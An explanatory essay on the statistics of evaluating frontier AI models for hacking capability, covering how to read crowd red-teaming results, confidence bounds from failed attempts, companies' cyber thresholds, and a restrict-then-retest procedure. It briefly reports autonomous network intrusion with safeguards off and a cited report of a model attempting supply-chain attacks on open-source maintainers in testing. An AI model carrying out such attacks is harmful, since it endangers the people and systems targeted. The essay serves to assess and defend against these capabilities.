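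These percentages apply only to repeated attacks on Zero Energy under the same conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main conditions: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. It is uncertain how much the error helped, so a rerun without it would be valuable. Without defenders, the model also faced no consequences for failed attempts that would have been easy to notice.

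Selective reporting is possible even when every run succeeds. Thesis9 reports that the quickest of 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run takes longer and probably costs more, so someone estimating the cost of such an attack needs the median cost.

### When every try fails

A failed search can be evidence that a model is safe, but the evidence is often weaker than it looks. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this outcome 5% of the time satisfies

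(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1% with 300 failures and about 0.1% with 3,000.

Even success rates this low may be enough for an attacker. For an attacker with 1,000 tries to have less than a 10% chance of success, the rate per try must be below about 0.01%. To be 95% confident that it is, evaluators need around 28,000 tries without a success, or 28 for every try the attacker could make. An evaluator with a smaller budget than the attacker can't get this assurance by counting failures.

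People in a crowd also repeat one another's ideas. Suppose 3,000 failed entries are small variations on 20 approaches, and each approach either works fairly often or never works. The failures are good evidence that none of the 20 works, but weak evidence about any other approach. If the 20 were a random sample of what people might think of, the 95% upper limit on the share of working approaches would be about 14%, rather than the 0.1% for 3,000 independent entries. A skilled attacker may also think of approaches that nobody in the crowd would.

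Some causes of failure affect every contestant at once. If they all use the public version of a model, its safeguards may block every entry, although an attacker who bypassed them would get further. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore call for outside evaluators to have deeper access, such as versions that don't refuse requests. They note that evaluators often get days instead of weeks to test a model, and that two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can fix broken tests and rerun surprising results.

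People who succeed may keep quiet. A working attack could be worth more to a criminal than the prize, and a company may not want to reveal its best tools. So a lack of winning entries doesn't show that nobody succeeded. A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability needs other evidence, such as tests by a well-equipped team and results showing that the model fails at earlier steps that the capability requires.

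### What developers' frameworks require

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in published safety frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares six companies' hacking thresholds as of January 2026. Most concern either significant help to people with little expertise or attacks that a model can carry out from start to finish by itself. None of the listed thresholds includes a success rate or a number of tries.

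Different thresholds therefore require different evidence. Meta's first threshold concerns an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, so 12 successes in 12 attempts on such a network would be direct evidence. One version of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real world critical systems". Success on one simulated network can't show that a model can do this to many systems. It is more relevant to the other version, which concerns new strategies for attacking hardened targets. Thresholds that mention "significant" or "material" help require an uplift study, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have no common definition of "significant".

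The same report says evaluators give agents tools and improved prompts to find the upper limit of what a model could do. It also notes that a lack of standard methods makes companies' results hard to compare. If one company's model reaches a threshold and another's doesn't, the difference may be due to how much effort each company made or how many times it tried. The forum advises companies to base decisions on several tests, because a single one will rarely settle the matter, but says nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

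A company could make its threshold easier to test by specifying an attacker-matched search. For example, it might say that a model crosses the threshold if a team of five professionals, with one month and $100,000, can build a set-up that succeeds in at least half of its runs on new, well-protected networks. These numbers are arbitrary, and a much lower success rate might be alarming for a more destructive attack. But publishing them in advance would stop the company from choosing a convenient level of effort after seeing the results.

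### False alarms, missed dangers and temporary precautions

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a catastrophic capability is worse than raising a false alarm, so statistical corrections should be lenient. When researchers run many tests, a strict correction such as Bonferroni can hide a real danger. They recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. They also ask researchers who find no significant effect to test whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter, instead of treating the result as proof of safety.

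False alarms have costs too. The hacking skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it, so an unnecessary restriction can leave software less secure. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one. If a missed danger costs M and an unnecessary restriction costs F, restricting the model is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real exceeds

F / (F + M).

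If a miss is 20 times as costly, that threshold is about 5%.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability. A crowd search would produce an alarming result 90% of the time if the model has it, and 40% of the time if it doesn't, because so many people are trying prompts. After such a result, the probability rises to only 20%. That is enough to justify a restriction, even though the alarm is probably false.

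A retest can resolve most of this uncertainty. If it detects a real capability 95% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, a second positive result raises the probability that the model has the capability to 83%, and a negative result lowers it to 1.3%, below the 5% threshold. If a miss did 1,000 times as much harm as a restriction, the threshold would be 0.1%, and one negative retest wouldn't be enough to lift the restriction.

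A developer could respond to a crowd's success in four steps:

1. Someone other than the winner checks the record of the successful run for cheating, leaked answers and human help.
2. If the success appears real, the developer restricts the affected uses for a fixed period, such as two weeks, while trusted defenders keep their access.
3. Independent evaluators run the winning set-up, unchanged, a fixed number of times on new targets.
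4. The developer lifts or extends the restriction under a rule that it published before the retest.

With this procedure, a lucky result can cause a short delay but not a permanent ban, and the model is less exposed to attackers while the evaluators work. The end date keeps a temporary restriction from continuing only because nobody reviews it. The restriction shouldn't lift automatically if the retest is late, since a developer could then escape it by delaying the retest.

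OpenAI took a similar approach before it released GPT-6 Astra. After preliminary tests, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. Without waiting for proof, it increased its testing of safeguards and security to suit a model with those capabilities. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI later released the model as its first at that threshold. The early warning was right, but one case can't show how often such warnings would be false.
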